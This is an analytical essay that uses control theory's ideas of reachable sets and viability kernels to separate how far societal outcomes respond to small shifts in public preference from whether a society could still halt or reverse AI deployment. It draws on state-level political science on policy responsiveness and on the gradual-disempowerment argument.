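# Local responsiveness and global reachability of societal outcomes under AI

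## Two questions about a society's influence over its future

People shape their society's future by voting, buying, working, striking, suing and protesting. How much influence this gives them depends on which of two questions one asks. The first is whether outcomes would shift if people wanted something slightly different from what they want now. The second is whether people could get something very different if they wanted it. For example, a country that adjusts its tax rates and bus routes whenever public opinion changes may still be unable to do without cars by next year, however much its people come to want that.

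The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because some writers fear that societies will lose the ability to stop or reverse its spread, even while elections and markets still respond to voters and customers. Control theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how far inputs can steer a system, has terms for describing such a loss precisely.

### A society as a system that people steer

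The *state* of a society is the set of facts relevant to the question at hand, such as how much computing power runs AI models, how many firms depend on them, and which laws are in force. The *drift* is how the state changes when nobody tries to change its course. It includes much human activity, because firms and households go about their ordinary business without trying to influence the outcome in question.

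*Collective effort* is the pressure people actually apply to an outcome through votes, spending, work, law and protest. Preferences produce effort, but wanting an outcome is easier than working for it, so effort may not rise in step with preferences. A population might come to want an outcome twice as much when it already votes, strikes and spends as much as it can. Its *effort ceiling* is the most effort it can apply, however strong its preferences. The *horizon* is the time allowed between a change in preferences and when the outcome is judged.

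With x for the state, f(x) for the drift, u for collective effort, U for the ceiling and T for the horizon, the simplest version is:

dx/dt = f(x) + u, with |u| ≤ U, from now until T.

*Local responsiveness* is how much x at time T changes when preferences shift a little and u changes accordingly. The *reachable set* is, roughly, every x that can result by time T when u takes any values the ceiling permits.

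A car approaching a junction has both properties. Suppose it is travelling at 20 metres per second, the junction is 30 metres ahead, and the brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second each second. The state is the car's position and speed, the drift is its continued motion at 20 metres per second, the effort is the driver's use of the wheel and pedal, and the horizon corresponds to the distance left before the junction. The wheel and the brake both work. Light braking, which slows the car by 1 metre per second each second, brings it to the junction at about 18.4 metres per second, and braking twice as hard brings it there at about 16.7. Pressing harder lowers the speed further, but even full braking only gets it down to 10, because stopping from 20 metres per second takes 40 metres and the driver has 30.

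A passenger who tested the controls by tapping them would find nothing wrong. Nothing is wrong with them, either. Ten metres earlier, the same brakes would have stopped the car at the line. (The comparison flatters societies in one respect, which is that a car has one driver.)

### Influence as a difference

Both questions rest on the same idea of influence. People influence an outcome if it would have been different had their preferences been different. Philosophers call this counterfactual dependence, and political scientists have long used it to define power. Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) defines power over other people as getting them to do things they "would not otherwise" do. By this definition, a policeman who diverts traffic from its usual route has power over the drivers, but someone who stands on a street corner and commands them to keep to the right does not, because they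 would have done so anyway.

Dahl measured the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities. If the US Senate would raise taxes with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal from the president, and 0.1 without one, the appeal's power is 0.3. The 0.1 is the baseline, Dahl's "otherwise". *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a formal study of how people lose control to AI advisers, identifies this baseline with a system's default dynamics, or drift.

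The baseline matters because people can get what they want without having any influence. The political theorist Brian Barry called this luck. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) reports his view that a country whose interests happen to coincide with those of the United States is luckier than its neighbour, but no more powerful. A whole society can be lucky in the same way if it happens to drift in the direction most people want. The outcome then matches the majority's wishes, a property known as *congruence*, but the match alone is not evidence that the outcome would change if those wishes did.

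The definition so far doesn't specify how large a difference in preferences is meant, and the answer can depend on this. Dahl imagined a student, Jones, who has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from the teacher doesn't change that chance, but a threat to fail Jones raises it to ninety-nine in a hundred. The teacher therefore has no power over Jones's reading through polite requests, but nearly as much as anyone could have through threats. Similarly, if 60% of voters in a referendum favour a measure, a shift of one point doesn't change the result, but a shift of eleven points defeats the measure. The car is the opposite case, since small efforts have an effect but the largest one falls short.

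Philosophers of causation have encountered the same gap. In his later work, David Lewis held that one event influences another if a range of "not-too-distant alterations" to the first would have altered the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) tests this with an example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock hits it first. A small change to Suzy's throw would slightly change how the bottle breaks, while a similar change to Billy's would make no difference. But if Billy had thrown much earlier, his rock would have broken the bottle. Lewis has to rule that alteration too distant to count, which requires a measure of distance that his definition does not supply.

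Barry's notion of power, by contrast, emphasizes large differences. For Barry, an actor has more power the more opposition it can overcome, so a test under mild opposition reveals little about how much power it has. When the actor is a whole society, the opposition includes the drift as well as the people who resist.

Dahl also set no upper limit on the time between an exercise of power and the response, requiring only that there be some lag, "however small". A law against selling new petrol cars barely changes the mix of cars on the road in its first month, but may change it greatly within fifteen years. A claim that people influence an outcome is therefore incomplete unless it states how far their preferences would have to differ and how long the outcome has to respond.

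### Why societal systems might stop serving people

The best-known argument that AI could weaken people's collective influence is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper examines what happens if AI merely becomes a better substitute for people, one role at a time, rather than the familiar scenario in which an AI system suddenly seizes control.

Their argument has six steps. First, they take the economy, culture and states to be fairly well aligned at present, meaning that these systems broadly satisfy what humans want. Second, they argue that this alignment is maintained explicitly, through actions such as voting and consumer choice, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought to run. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers, for example, has reasons to educate them and keep them tolerably content, whatever its constitution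 provides. Third, AI takes over much of that labour and thought, both supports weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want. Fourth, where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did. Fifth, problems spread from one system to another, because economic power buys political influence and political influence protects economic power. The sixth step is the end point, a humanity "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" and, in the worst case, unable to secure its own survival.

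The present economy clearly depends on people's work and spending. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures in which labour receives around 60% of US output and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. It is harder to show that taking people out of a system would weaken its tie to their interests. The closest thing to a test is the rentier state, which lives mainly on oil revenue or similar income and can listen less to its citizens because it does not need their taxes. This evidence is suggestive, but it concerns only states, and rentier states still depend on human officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the implicit support human interests get from this dependence is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen its absence.

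Lukes and Haglund give a reason not to count that implicit support as Barry's luck, even though people receive schools and groceries without having to press for them. They argue that business owners constrain governments simply by pursuing their normal business, and that calling this luck hides a form of power. The same reasoning applies to workers. A government that needs their work must consider that they could withdraw it, even in a year when nobody strikes. Human labour would then keep the drift tolerable and also raise the effort ceiling by giving people something to withhold. AI that replaced human labour could weaken both effects.

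Kulveit and colleagues come close to distinguishing responsiveness from reach when they write that societal systems "may continue to function as requested locally" while the overall incentives of civilisation become detached from human welfare. They add that this drift can occur while every AI system follows its own specification correctly. "Locally" here refers to particular requests and tasks, which is not quite the same as outcomes responding to small shifts in what a population wants. They do not define a set of reachable outcomes, but they do argue that the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible", which is a claim about reach.

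*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which classifies the ways AI might end human control, distinguishes having little influence in a given state of the world from being permanently disempowered. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. Kulveit and colleagues think it is still possible to intervene.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario leaves out society's reaction. On his reading, Kulveit and colleagues model only feedback that makes the problem worse, and depict a population sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects mobilisation, conflict and reversals, some of them set off by the anticipation of advanced AI alone. This criticism is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss counter-measures and argue that some would backfire.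 For instance, a state that redistributes the profits of AI makes its citizens dependent on the state. Still, Jedlička is right that effort depends on events, and that an alarmed public pushes harder than a calm one. Whether it can push hard enough is a separate question, and his mechanisms give much more reason to expect u to rise than to think that U is high.

### Three meanings of a halt

Stopping AI is the obvious test of a society's reach, but the phrase covers at least three targets.

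One is that developers stop training stronger frontier models, the most capable AI models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to this effect for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor runs down to 10²², but let people keep using existing AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that blocks training above a threshold.

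*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's bill in the US Congress, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is operating. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported the bill's launch that September. The bill would also ban the deployment of superintelligent systems and provide for their destruction. Its definition includes systems that match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which on a generous reading could cover models already in use.

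A different target is for AI deployment to stop growing. The nearest legislation is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which reached the US Senate in March 2026. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, describes a temporary ban on building new data centres and expanding existing ones until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. The idea has support in both parties. Republican senator Josh Hawley called for a moratorium in November 2026, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). However, a freeze on construction would only roughly approximate a freeze on deployment, because existing data centres would keep running and more efficient models would let the same machines serve more users.

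The most demanding target is a return to an earlier level of deployment, such as that of 2023. Firms would have to give up systems around which they have reorganised their work. Scher and colleagues deliberately avoid this in their proposed treaty, and note that controls on running models would require more invasive measures than controls on training them. Their draft allows clusters of up to 16 high-end chips outside monitored facilities, and a return to an earlier level might have to cover those too.

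A hypothetical example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose that deployment would grow by 10 units a year without intervention, and that society's greatest possible effort lowers that growth by 12 units a year. Society can then stop the growth and even reduce deployment by up to 2 units a year. A reduction of 10 units would take at least five years, so it is reachable within six years but not within three. If the greatest possible effort lowered growth by only 9 units a year, any effort would still slow the growth, but society could not stop it.

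Training needs a separate calculation, because its target is the capability of the strongest model and different people control it. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the research, whereas deployment involves everyone who uses AI. Halting training therefore looks easier than halting deployment, but it would get harder to maintain over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a run of less than 4 × 10²² operations would achieve what 10²⁴ achieves now, which is why their treaty restricts research as well as chips. Even a complete halt to training would not stop existing models from spreading, so deployment could keep growing.

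## Local responsiveness: how outcomes follow small changes in preference

Local responsiveness is the difference in outcome between two futures at the horizon, divided by the difference in preference between them. In one future, people keep wanting what they want now. In the other, they want slightly more or less of something from today on, and everything else starts out the same.

Let p be the collective preference on some scale, such as the percentage of voters who support a measure, and let p₀ be its present value. Let x(T, p) be the outcome at time T if preference moves to p now and stays there. Local responsiveness is then the derivative

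R(T) = ∂x(T, p)/∂p, at p = p₀.

Nobody can observe an infinitely small shift, so the practical version is a finite difference, with a small shift δ:

R(T) ≈ [x(T, p₀ + δ) − x(T, p₀)] / δ.

The two outcomes in the brackets are for the same date. Suppose the average monthly rent in a city will rise from 1,000 to 1,200 over five years if opinion stays as it is, but only to 1,150 if support for rent control rises by five points. The rent in year five is then 50 lower, so R(5) is −10 per point of support. Tenants may still conclude that their change of mind achieved nothing, because rents rise either way. Comparing this year's rent with the rent in five years would mix the effect of opinion with the upward drift in both futures.

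Preferences affect outcomes through effort, so low local responsiveness can mean either that effort hardly rose or that it rose and made little difference. For example, if the public becomes more worried about air pollution but votes exactly as before, even an attentive government will respond little.

The definition covers only small shifts, and a slope measured near p₀ need not hold far from it.

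### Gain, lag and sign

The *gain* is how far the outcome eventually moves for each unit of change in preference, and the *lag* is how long it takes to get there. To see why both matter, suppose the minimum wage that voters want rises permanently by $1 in two states. State A eventually raises its minimum wage by 80 cents, covering a tenth of the remaining distance each year. State B eventually raises its by only 40 cents, but covers half the remaining distance each year.

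| Years after the shift | Rise in State A | Rise in State B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 cents | 20 cents |
| 5 | 33 cents | 39 cents |
| 10 | 52 cents | 40 cents |
| 20 | 70 cents | 40 cents |

Which state is more responsive depends on the time horizon. State B is more than twice as responsive as State A after one year, but State A is clearly more responsive after ten.

The sign gives the direction of the response. In the rent example it is negative because support for rent control lowers rents, as its supporters want. A response can also go against people's wishes, either from the start or after first matching them. If a city widens a road because residents want shorter journeys, journeys may be shorter for a year or two and then lengthen again as the new lanes attract more drivers.

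The meaning of a responsiveness value also depends on the units. If preference and policy are both measured in dollars, a responsiveness of 1 means that policy moves exactly as far as opinion. It doesn't mean this if preference is a percentage of voters and policy is a law that a state either has or lacks.

### How political scientists estimate it

Researchers can't run both futures, so they look for comparisons that might stand in for them. One approach compares places. Matsusaka (2025), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, gives the usual equation as

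Y = α + βY* + e,

where Y is what a legislator does, Y* is what the legislator's constituents want, and e covers everything else. The coefficient β is the responsiveness. If legislators took no notice of their constituents, and nothing else tied the two together, β would be zero.

This slope equals the derivative defined above only if places with different preferences don't also differ in other ways that affect policy. They often do. For example, a rich state may want better schools and also find them easier to pay for. The method also leaves the time horizon vague. The difference between the laws of Massachusetts and Mississippi reflects generations of adjustment, so it doesn't show what would happen in Mississippi within five years if opinion there moved a little towards that of Massachusetts.

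The other approach follows the same places over time and tests whether opinion in one year predicts later changes in policy. This sets a time horizon for the response and puts the supposed cause before the effect. It is still not an experiment, because a recession could lead both voters and politicians to favour higher unemployment benefits without either group influencing the other. Policy also affects opinion. People who get the extra spending they asked for often stop asking for more, so when a government responds quickly, opinion data can show little sign of the demand it met.

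### Evidence from the US states

The American states suit both methods, since they have similar institutions but different publics. Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, used national surveys to estimate each state's support for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. They found that policy was highly responsive to opinion on the specific issue, even after controlling for other influences, but matched what the majority wanted only about half the time.

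In the states that Lax and Phillips studied, policy matched majority opinion half the time, which is as often as it would if states decided by tossing a coin. Yet support for a policy made a large difference to whether a state had it, and under coin tossing it would make none. The two findings are compatible. Suppose, for example, that every state adopts a policy once support passes 65% and never before. Adoption then depends very strongly on opinion, but every state where support lies between 50% and 65% lacks a policy that most of its people want.

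*Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a later study of health care and immigration, confirmed the deficit with newer data but found some improvement on seven prominent issues. It also found that states were more likely to bring policy into line with opinion when the majority was large.

Lax and Phillips also found that policy responds too much to a state's general ideology and to party, which is a second source of mismatch. Liberal states end up with laws more liberal than their voters want, and conservative states with laws more conservative. A steeper slope would increase this mismatch.

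The main evidence on speed is from Caughey and Warshaw (2017), in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, who tracked the liberalism of state publics and state policies from 1936 to 2014. More liberal publics got more liberal policy in later years, on economic issues and especially on social ones. Large policy changes came through small steps that added up over many years, which makes these states look more like State A than State B. The effect would look weak after one year, and a voter who wanted a large change by the next election would probably be disappointed. Caughey and Warshaw also found that responsiveness increased over the eight decades, and they describe their results as reassuring on the whole.

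The lag depends partly on how opinion affects policy. If voters must first replace their politicians, little can change before an election. Caughey and Warshaw found that changes in party control accounted for only a fraction of the response, and inferred that sitting officials adapt. The Niskanen Center's *Can state politicians be held accountable to the public?*, an interview that covers their later book *Dynamic Democracy*, attributes some of this adaptation to officials' fear of losing the next election.

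By contrast, evidence on individual legislators suggests that they often don't follow their districts' preferences. Matsusaka, in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (2026), examined how state legislators voted on laws that later went to a referendum. When a legislator's ideology conflicted with what the district wanted, the legislator followed ideology 72% of the time. Legislators in competitive seats were no more likely to vote with their districts than those in safe seats, and legislators barred by term limits from running again were no less likely to do so than those who could run. Matsusaka concludes that representation works mainly because voters elect people who already share their views.

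The two findings conflict less than they appear to. A state's policy can shift without any legislator changing sides, if leaders bring different bills to a vote. The time horizons are also very different, since Matsusaka compared legislators on single votes, while Caughey and Warshaw followed whole states for decades. Still, if Matsusaka is right about single votes, representatives are unlikely to change their positions within a few months of a shift in opinion in their districts.

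### Slope and agreement

The minimum wage is unusually easy to compare with public preferences because both can be measured in dollars. *Responsiveness without Representation* (Simonovits, Guess and Nagler 2019) made this comparison for the US states. States where people wanted a higher minimum wage tended to have a higher one, but in every state the actual minimum was lower than people wanted, by about two dollars on average.

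Simonovits and Bor (2023), in *Stability and change in the opinion–policy relationship*, repeated the exercise for four years between 2014 and 2021. The minimum wage that people wanted rose markedly, and on average state policy rose closely in step with it, so the gap between them stayed about the same size. The changes alone would suggest that the political system was working well, but workers on the minimum wage still earned less per hour than most people thought they should. In many states policy lagged behind opinion and the gap widened, while other states raised the minimum by more than opinion had moved and closed the gap.

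Institutions may affect slope and agreement differently. Simonovits and colleagues found a much smaller gap between policy and opinion in states that allow forms of direct democracy, such as citizens' initiatives. Caughey and Warshaw found no sign that direct democracy made policy more responsive over time. The contrast is only suggestive, because the first study concerns a single policy and the second an overall index. But we would expect it if initiatives corrected the level of a policy without making it follow opinion any faster.

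Matsusaka uses the minimum wage to show that responding to a change in preference can make representation worse. Caughey and Warshaw had written that in a perfectly responsive democracy, a $1 rise in the minimum wage people want would produce a $1 rise in the actual minimum. Matsusaka agrees that this holds if policy starts out where people want it. Suppose instead that the minimum wage is $11 and people want $10, then change their minds and want $11. If the government does nothing, they now have the minimum they want, but if it responds in full, it raises the minimum to $12, which is still $1 too high.

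He then compares two groups of citizens, each with a minimum wage of $11. Group A wants $10 and group B wants $8. Both then come to want a dollar more, so A wants $11 and B wants $9. A's government keeps the minimum wage at $11, and B's raises it to $12. By the usual measure, A's government has a responsiveness of 0 and B's has a perfect 1. But A's citizens now have the wage they want, while B's minimum wage is still $3 higher than its citizens want. B's government would have done better to keep the wage at $11, which would have reduced the gap to $2.

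Neither responsiveness nor agreement measures which outcomes a government can reach. Suppose that B's constitution limits any change in the minimum wage to $1 a year. Within a year, B's government can set any wage from $10 to $12, so it can't reach the $9 that its citizens want, even though it responded to them to the cent. It can reach $9 within two years. A's government kept the wage at $11, which it could have done with complete freedom to set wages or with no power to change them. Its responsiveness would be zero and its agreement perfect in either case.

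### Matsusaka's test on 4,192 votes

Responsiveness and congruence might still go together in practice, even if they don't logically have to. To find out, Matsusaka needed cases in which legislators and their constituents had decided the same question. In 23 American states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a referendum on a law that the legislature has just passed. He found 33 laws challenged this way, in ten states, for which he could get the referendum result in each legislator's district. Their subjects included same-sex marriage, cash bail and hunting wolves from aeroplanes. He could then compare 4,192 votes by legislators with the votes of their districts.

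Legislators voted with the majority of their district 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random voting. Responsiveness was 1.08, meaning that when support in a district was one percentage point higher, its legislator was 1.08 percentage points more likely to vote yes.

Matsusaka then calculated responsiveness and congruence separately for each law in each chamber, which gave 66 pairs. Chambers with steeper slopes did not have higher agreement, and differences in responsiveness accounted for only 0.6% of the variation in congruence.

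The extreme cases show how responsiveness can differ from the share of legislators who vote with their districts. Responsiveness was highest, at 6.71, in the North Dakota senate's 2015 vote to allow corporate dairy and pig farms. Senators from districts less opposed to the bill were much more likely to vote yes, which produced the steep slope, but only 35.6% of senators voted with their districts. The bill passed, and the state's voters later repealed it. The slope was −5.88 in the California senate's 1998 vote on a gambling agreement with the Pala tribe. Senators were less likely to vote yes where support was higher, but 75% of them still voted with their districts.

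Some of this looks like noise. The 66 pairs average about 64 votes each, so a few senators can noticeably change a slope, and noisy slopes would predict congruence poorly even if the two were related. Matsusaka's comparisons between large groups of votes are therefore more convincing.

| Votes compared | Congruence | Responsiveness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laws that voters approved / repealed | 79.6% / 48.8% | 2.69 / 3.20 |
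| States with / without term limits | 61.4% / 71.3% | 3.17 / 2.67 |
| Lower / upper chambers | 66.3% / 66.4% | 2.93 / 2.66 |
| Competitive / safe districts | 60.4% / 67.7% | 2.80 / 2.82 |

The first row is the most damaging to responsiveness as a measure. Legislators were far more closely aligned with their districts on the laws that voters kept than on those they rejected, as one would hope, yet responsiveness was higher on the rejected laws. The measures also give different results for term limits, and responsiveness does not detect the difference between competitive and safe districts at all. Both measures show that the two chambers are much alike.

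These slopes are well above 1.08 because they compare legislators who voted on the same law in the same chamber, while the overall figure pools all the laws. Every law in the sample passed, so many legislators voted yes even on laws their voters disliked, which probably flattens the overall slope. The same votes can therefore give a responsiveness of about 1 or about 3, depending on which legislators one compares.

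The sample also contains few laws that everyone likes, because citizens rarely force referendums on them. Matsusaka therefore regards 66% as a likely lower bound for laws in general. He measured how legislators voted rather than how life in a state turned out.

### In defence of the slope

Matsusaka recommends congruence for testing whether legislators do what their constituents want, and for that purpose he is clearly right. But congruence does not distinguish influence from what Barry called luck. If a thermostat is stuck at 20 degrees, a household that likes 20 degrees will be satisfied, and will discover that the dial is broken only when someone feels cold and turns it.

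Scudder and Grillos argue that we should expect some agreement between citizens and representatives simply because they already think alike, so agreement above zero isn't impressive. They add that perfect agreement isn't the right goal either, since a majority may want to strip a minority of its rights. They recommend using such measures to compare countries, periods and issues, rather than to judge a single figure.

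The choice of measure has affected at least one famous result. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reported that American policy responded more to the rich than to the poor. Matsusaka points to three later studies that found policy about equally congruent with both groups, or slightly more congruent with the poor. He takes this as a reason to revisit findings based on responsiveness. But both results can be true. If the rich and the poor want the same thing on most issues, a government that listened only to the rich would still satisfy the poor most of the time. Policy would then be largely congruent with the preferences of the poor, and only a measure of responsiveness could show that those preferences had no effect on it.

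Slopes can mislead in this respect too. If districts elect legislators who share their views, votes will line up with opinion across districts even if no legislator consults a constituent. Voters still have influence because they chose the legislators, but that influence works at the pace of elections. A better test of whether preferences matter is therefore whether policy changes after opinion changes. Matsusaka accepts that responsiveness may be the right measure for studies of such adjustment over time.

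## Reachability: which outcomes are available at all

Local responsiveness compares the future a society is heading for with one very close to it. The reachable set contains every state the society could bring about, including states that hardly anyone wants now. One finds it by working out where each possible course of effort would lead, regardless of which course people are likely to take.

### The reachable set

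The general rule for how the state changes is dx/dt = f(x, u). It allows the same effort u to achieve more in some states than in others, which the simple sum of drift and effort did not. At every moment, u must belong to a set 𝒰 of efforts that people can apply. The ceiling |u| ≤ U is the simplest such set. For a starting state x₀ and a horizon T, Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2025), in *Predictive Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions and its Application to Time-Varying Constraints*, define the reachable set in essentially this way:

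R_T(x₀) = {x₁ : some course of effort, within 𝒰 throughout, takes the system from x₀ to x₁ in time T}.

Effort can vary along the way, so the set includes the results of pushing hard and then resting, or of changing course halfway.

A rowing boat is on a river that flows at 3 km/h. The crew can rest or row upstream or downstream at up to 2 km/h through the water, so after an hour they will be between 1 and 5 km downstream of where they started. The range depends on how fast they can row and how long they have.

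| Top rowing speed | After 1 hour | After 2 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 km/h | 1 to 5 km downstream | 2 to 10 km downstream |
| 3 km/h | 0 to 6 km downstream | 0 to 12 km downstream |
| 4 km/h | 1 km upstream to 7 km downstream | 2 km upstream to 14 km downstream |

A stronger crew always has more places to choose from. With extra time, the only new places the weakest crew can reach are further downstream. It can be 1.5 km downstream after one hour but not after two, because by then the current has carried it past that point. The strongest crew gets further upstream the longer it rows.

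Some definitions of reachability count every state the system can pass through before the deadline, as well as those it can be in at the deadline. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2016) gives both versions. For the weakest crew, the wider definition adds the first kilometre of river. The difference matters for a claim such as "society can stop the growth of AI deployment within ten years", which could mean a pause at some point in the decade or a halt still in force at the end of it.

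The starting state matters because the drift differs from place to place. Suppose the river flows at 1 km/h above a bridge and at 3 km/h below it. A crew that rows at 2 km/h and starts above the bridge can reach any point on the river, given enough time. Once below the bridge, they can only move downstream, even though the boat handles as it did before.

A society has many more variables than a boat, and people can act directly on only some of them. Liu and Barabási review how this affects the effort needed to control linear networks, where each part responds in proportion to the parts connected to it. They measure effort as the square of the input, added up over time. Allowing more time reduces the effort at first, but beyond some point it may not reduce it any further, because pushing a system away from the state it naturally returns to takes some minimum effort, however slowly it is done.

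The effort also depends heavily on the direction of the change. If people can act on only one of a network's N parts, the effort needed in the hardest direction grows exponentially with N. It falls steeply if they can act on more parts. A state can therefore be reachable in principle but require far more effort than people could realistically make. Societies aren't linear networks, so the formulas don't carry over, but they too are probably much easier to move in some directions than in others.

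### Working back from the target

The *capture basin* of a target is the set of all starting states from which people could reach it through some permitted course of effort. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (Kittel, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2017) allows any finite time to reach the target. When there is a deadline, engineers speak of the backward reachable set, which Kuwajerwala and Chen (2020) describe as all the initial states from which an agent can reach the target within a certain time.

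For the car approaching a junction, the target is to stop at or before the line. At full braking, the car stops from speed v in v²/10 metres, which is 10 metres at 10 metres per second, 40 at 20, and 90 at 30. The capture basin therefore contains every combination of speed and distance from the line in which the distance is at least v²/10. A driver who stays at 20 metres per second leaves the basin 40 metres before the line.

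LaValle (2020) points out that the forward and backward definitions mirror each other. State B is in the reachable set of state A exactly when A is in the backward reachable set of B. The backward version is more convenient for finding out when an option will disappear, because it shows how close the drift has brought the present state to the edge of the basin.

### Arriving, staying and the way there

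A system may be able to reach a state but not remain in it. Wiltz and Dimarogonas give the example of a vehicle with a minimum speed, which can drive to a chosen point on an open plain but can't stop there. It can still avoid an obstacle forever by driving in circles if it starts far enough away. A distance of just over two turning radii is enough whichever way the vehicle is facing. At shorter distances the direction matters, and a vehicle heading straight for a wall may already be unable to avoid it.

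The *viability kernel* of a set of acceptable states contains every state from which some course of effort keeps the system within the set forever. The vehicle heading for the wall is in an acceptable state but outside the kernel. For a halt to frontier training, whether the United States and China could bring the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues into force is a question about a capture basin, while the viability kernel concerns whether they could keep it in force for decades as better algorithms make small training runs more powerful.

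Whether an outcome is available can depend on the route to it. Kittel and colleagues use a narrower capture basin, which counts only routes that stay within acceptable states until they reach the target. It can be much smaller than the ordinary one, because even a nearby target may require a detour. For example, a vehicle that can't stop or reverse can reach a point one metre behind it only by driving in a loop. Liu and Barabási report that in linear systems with fewer inputs than variables, almost every state has close neighbours that can be reached only by such a detour. If the detour leads through a famine or a war, people may reasonably consider the target unavailable.

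### Ducklings on a river

*Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) combined these ideas into a classification of states, with environmental policy in mind, and illustrated it with a rowing boat on a river. Kittel and colleagues restated the classification in terms of capture basins and viability kernels, using ducklings as the example instead of a boat.

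Ducklings in a river can illustrate reachability. The left side of the river has food and nesting places, and the right side has predators. The current represents drift, and swimming represents effort. Ducklings can swim against a gentle current but not up a waterfall.

| Region | What is still possible there | On the river |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shelter | Staying in acceptable states forever without effort | The nest |
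| Glade | Reaching a shelter without leaving acceptable states | The water around the nest |
| Lake | Staying in acceptable states through effort, or reaching a shelter by way of unacceptable ones | Calmer water below a waterfall, from which the only way to the nest leads past the predators |
| Backwater | Staying in acceptable states through effort, with no way to a shelter | Calm water below further waterfalls |
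| Eddy | Returning to acceptable states again and again, but never staying | A circular current that crosses both sides |
| Abyss | Returning to acceptable states a limited number of times at most | A ring of water inside the eddy |
| Trench | No return to acceptable states | The centre of the ring |

The ducklings' river ends at the backwater, so the last three rows come from the version with the boat.

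The classification depends on what can still happen, so a pleasant state can have poor prospects. Part of an abyss may lie on the good side of the river, where ducklings are well fed for now but doomed. Ducklings among the predators far upstream may still be able to swim to the nest, which ducklings in a comfortable backwater can never do. Heitzig and colleagues suggest that a backwater might resemble a "machine world", in which people control every detail of nature. They could live well while they kept the machinery running, but they could never stop, because the self-sustaining ecosystems would be gone.

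Heitzig and colleagues describe a *lake dilemma* faced by ducklings. The ducklings can stay on the good side of the lake by swimming for the rest of their lives, but they may tire and be carried off by the current, or they can cross the predators' side to reach the nest and never need to swim again. In some cases the choice has a deadline, as when a waterfall splits into two streams and the ducklings have only a moment to choose. Those that keep to the good side end up in a backwater, where they no longer have the choice.

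An invented farming example makes the dilemma more concrete. Two kinds of plant compete for a field, and each changes the soil to suit itself. The farmer needs plants to cover at least 65% of the field. Under normal harvesting, the less productive plant covers about 52%, while the more productive one would cover 79%. A farmer who has the less productive plant can raise its cover to 79% by halving the rate of harvesting, but must then keep to that rate permanently. The farmer can instead protect the more productive plant until it takes over, then return to normal harvesting. While one plant replaces the other, the soil suits neither, and cover falls below 65%.

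### Outcomes lost for good

A trench contains every state outside the capture basin of the acceptable states. No permitted effort leads from a trench back to an acceptable state, however long people keep trying. Being in a trench is a much stronger condition than missing a deadline. The car in the first example only misses a deadline, because it can't stop before the junction but can stop 10 metres beyond it.

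The same construction works for a single outcome. A society in any state outside the capture basin of "AI deployment at its 2023 level" can never reach that outcome. It is not necessarily in a trench, because other acceptable outcomes may still be reachable.

Heitzig and colleagues show how delay can lead to such a loss. In their example, a dirty technology and a clean one make the same product, and each gets cheaper as producers gain experience with it. If the government does nothing, the technology with the larger accumulated production takes over the market. The government can subsidise the clean technology, in effect halving its basic cost. If the dirty technology is only somewhat ahead, the subsidy lets the clean one overtake it. If the lead is too large, the subsidy still increases clean production, but the dirty technology wins. A society in the abyss still uses an acceptable amount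 of the dirty technology, but the subsidy can no longer stop that use from permanently exceeding the limit.

Whether an outcome is lost "for good" depends on which efforts 𝒰 includes. A government able to pay a larger subsidy could rescue some of these states. So a claim that an outcome is permanently lost is also a claim about everything people might do in future, including things nobody has thought of yet, which makes it hard to establish for a real society.

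### A small model of climate and the economy

Kittel and colleagues tried out their method on a model with three variables. A is the carbon in the atmosphere above the pre-industrial level, in billions of tonnes. Y is the world's yearly economic output. S is accumulated knowledge of renewable energy, which they measure by how much of it people have produced. With time in years, the equations are:

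dA/dt = E − A/50

dY/dt = (β − θA)Y

dS/dt = R − S/50

E stands for emissions and R for renewable energy use. The basic growth rate β is 3% a year, and climate damage, θA, cancels this growth when A reaches 350. Energy use rises in proportion to output, and renewables supply a larger share of that energy as S grows, because experience makes them cheaper.

A state is acceptable if A is below 345 and Y is above $40 trillion, the output in 2000. Kittel and colleagues estimate the present state as A = 240 and Y = $70 trillion, with S at an eighth of the level where renewables cost the same as fossil fuels. They call this estimate "quite rough".

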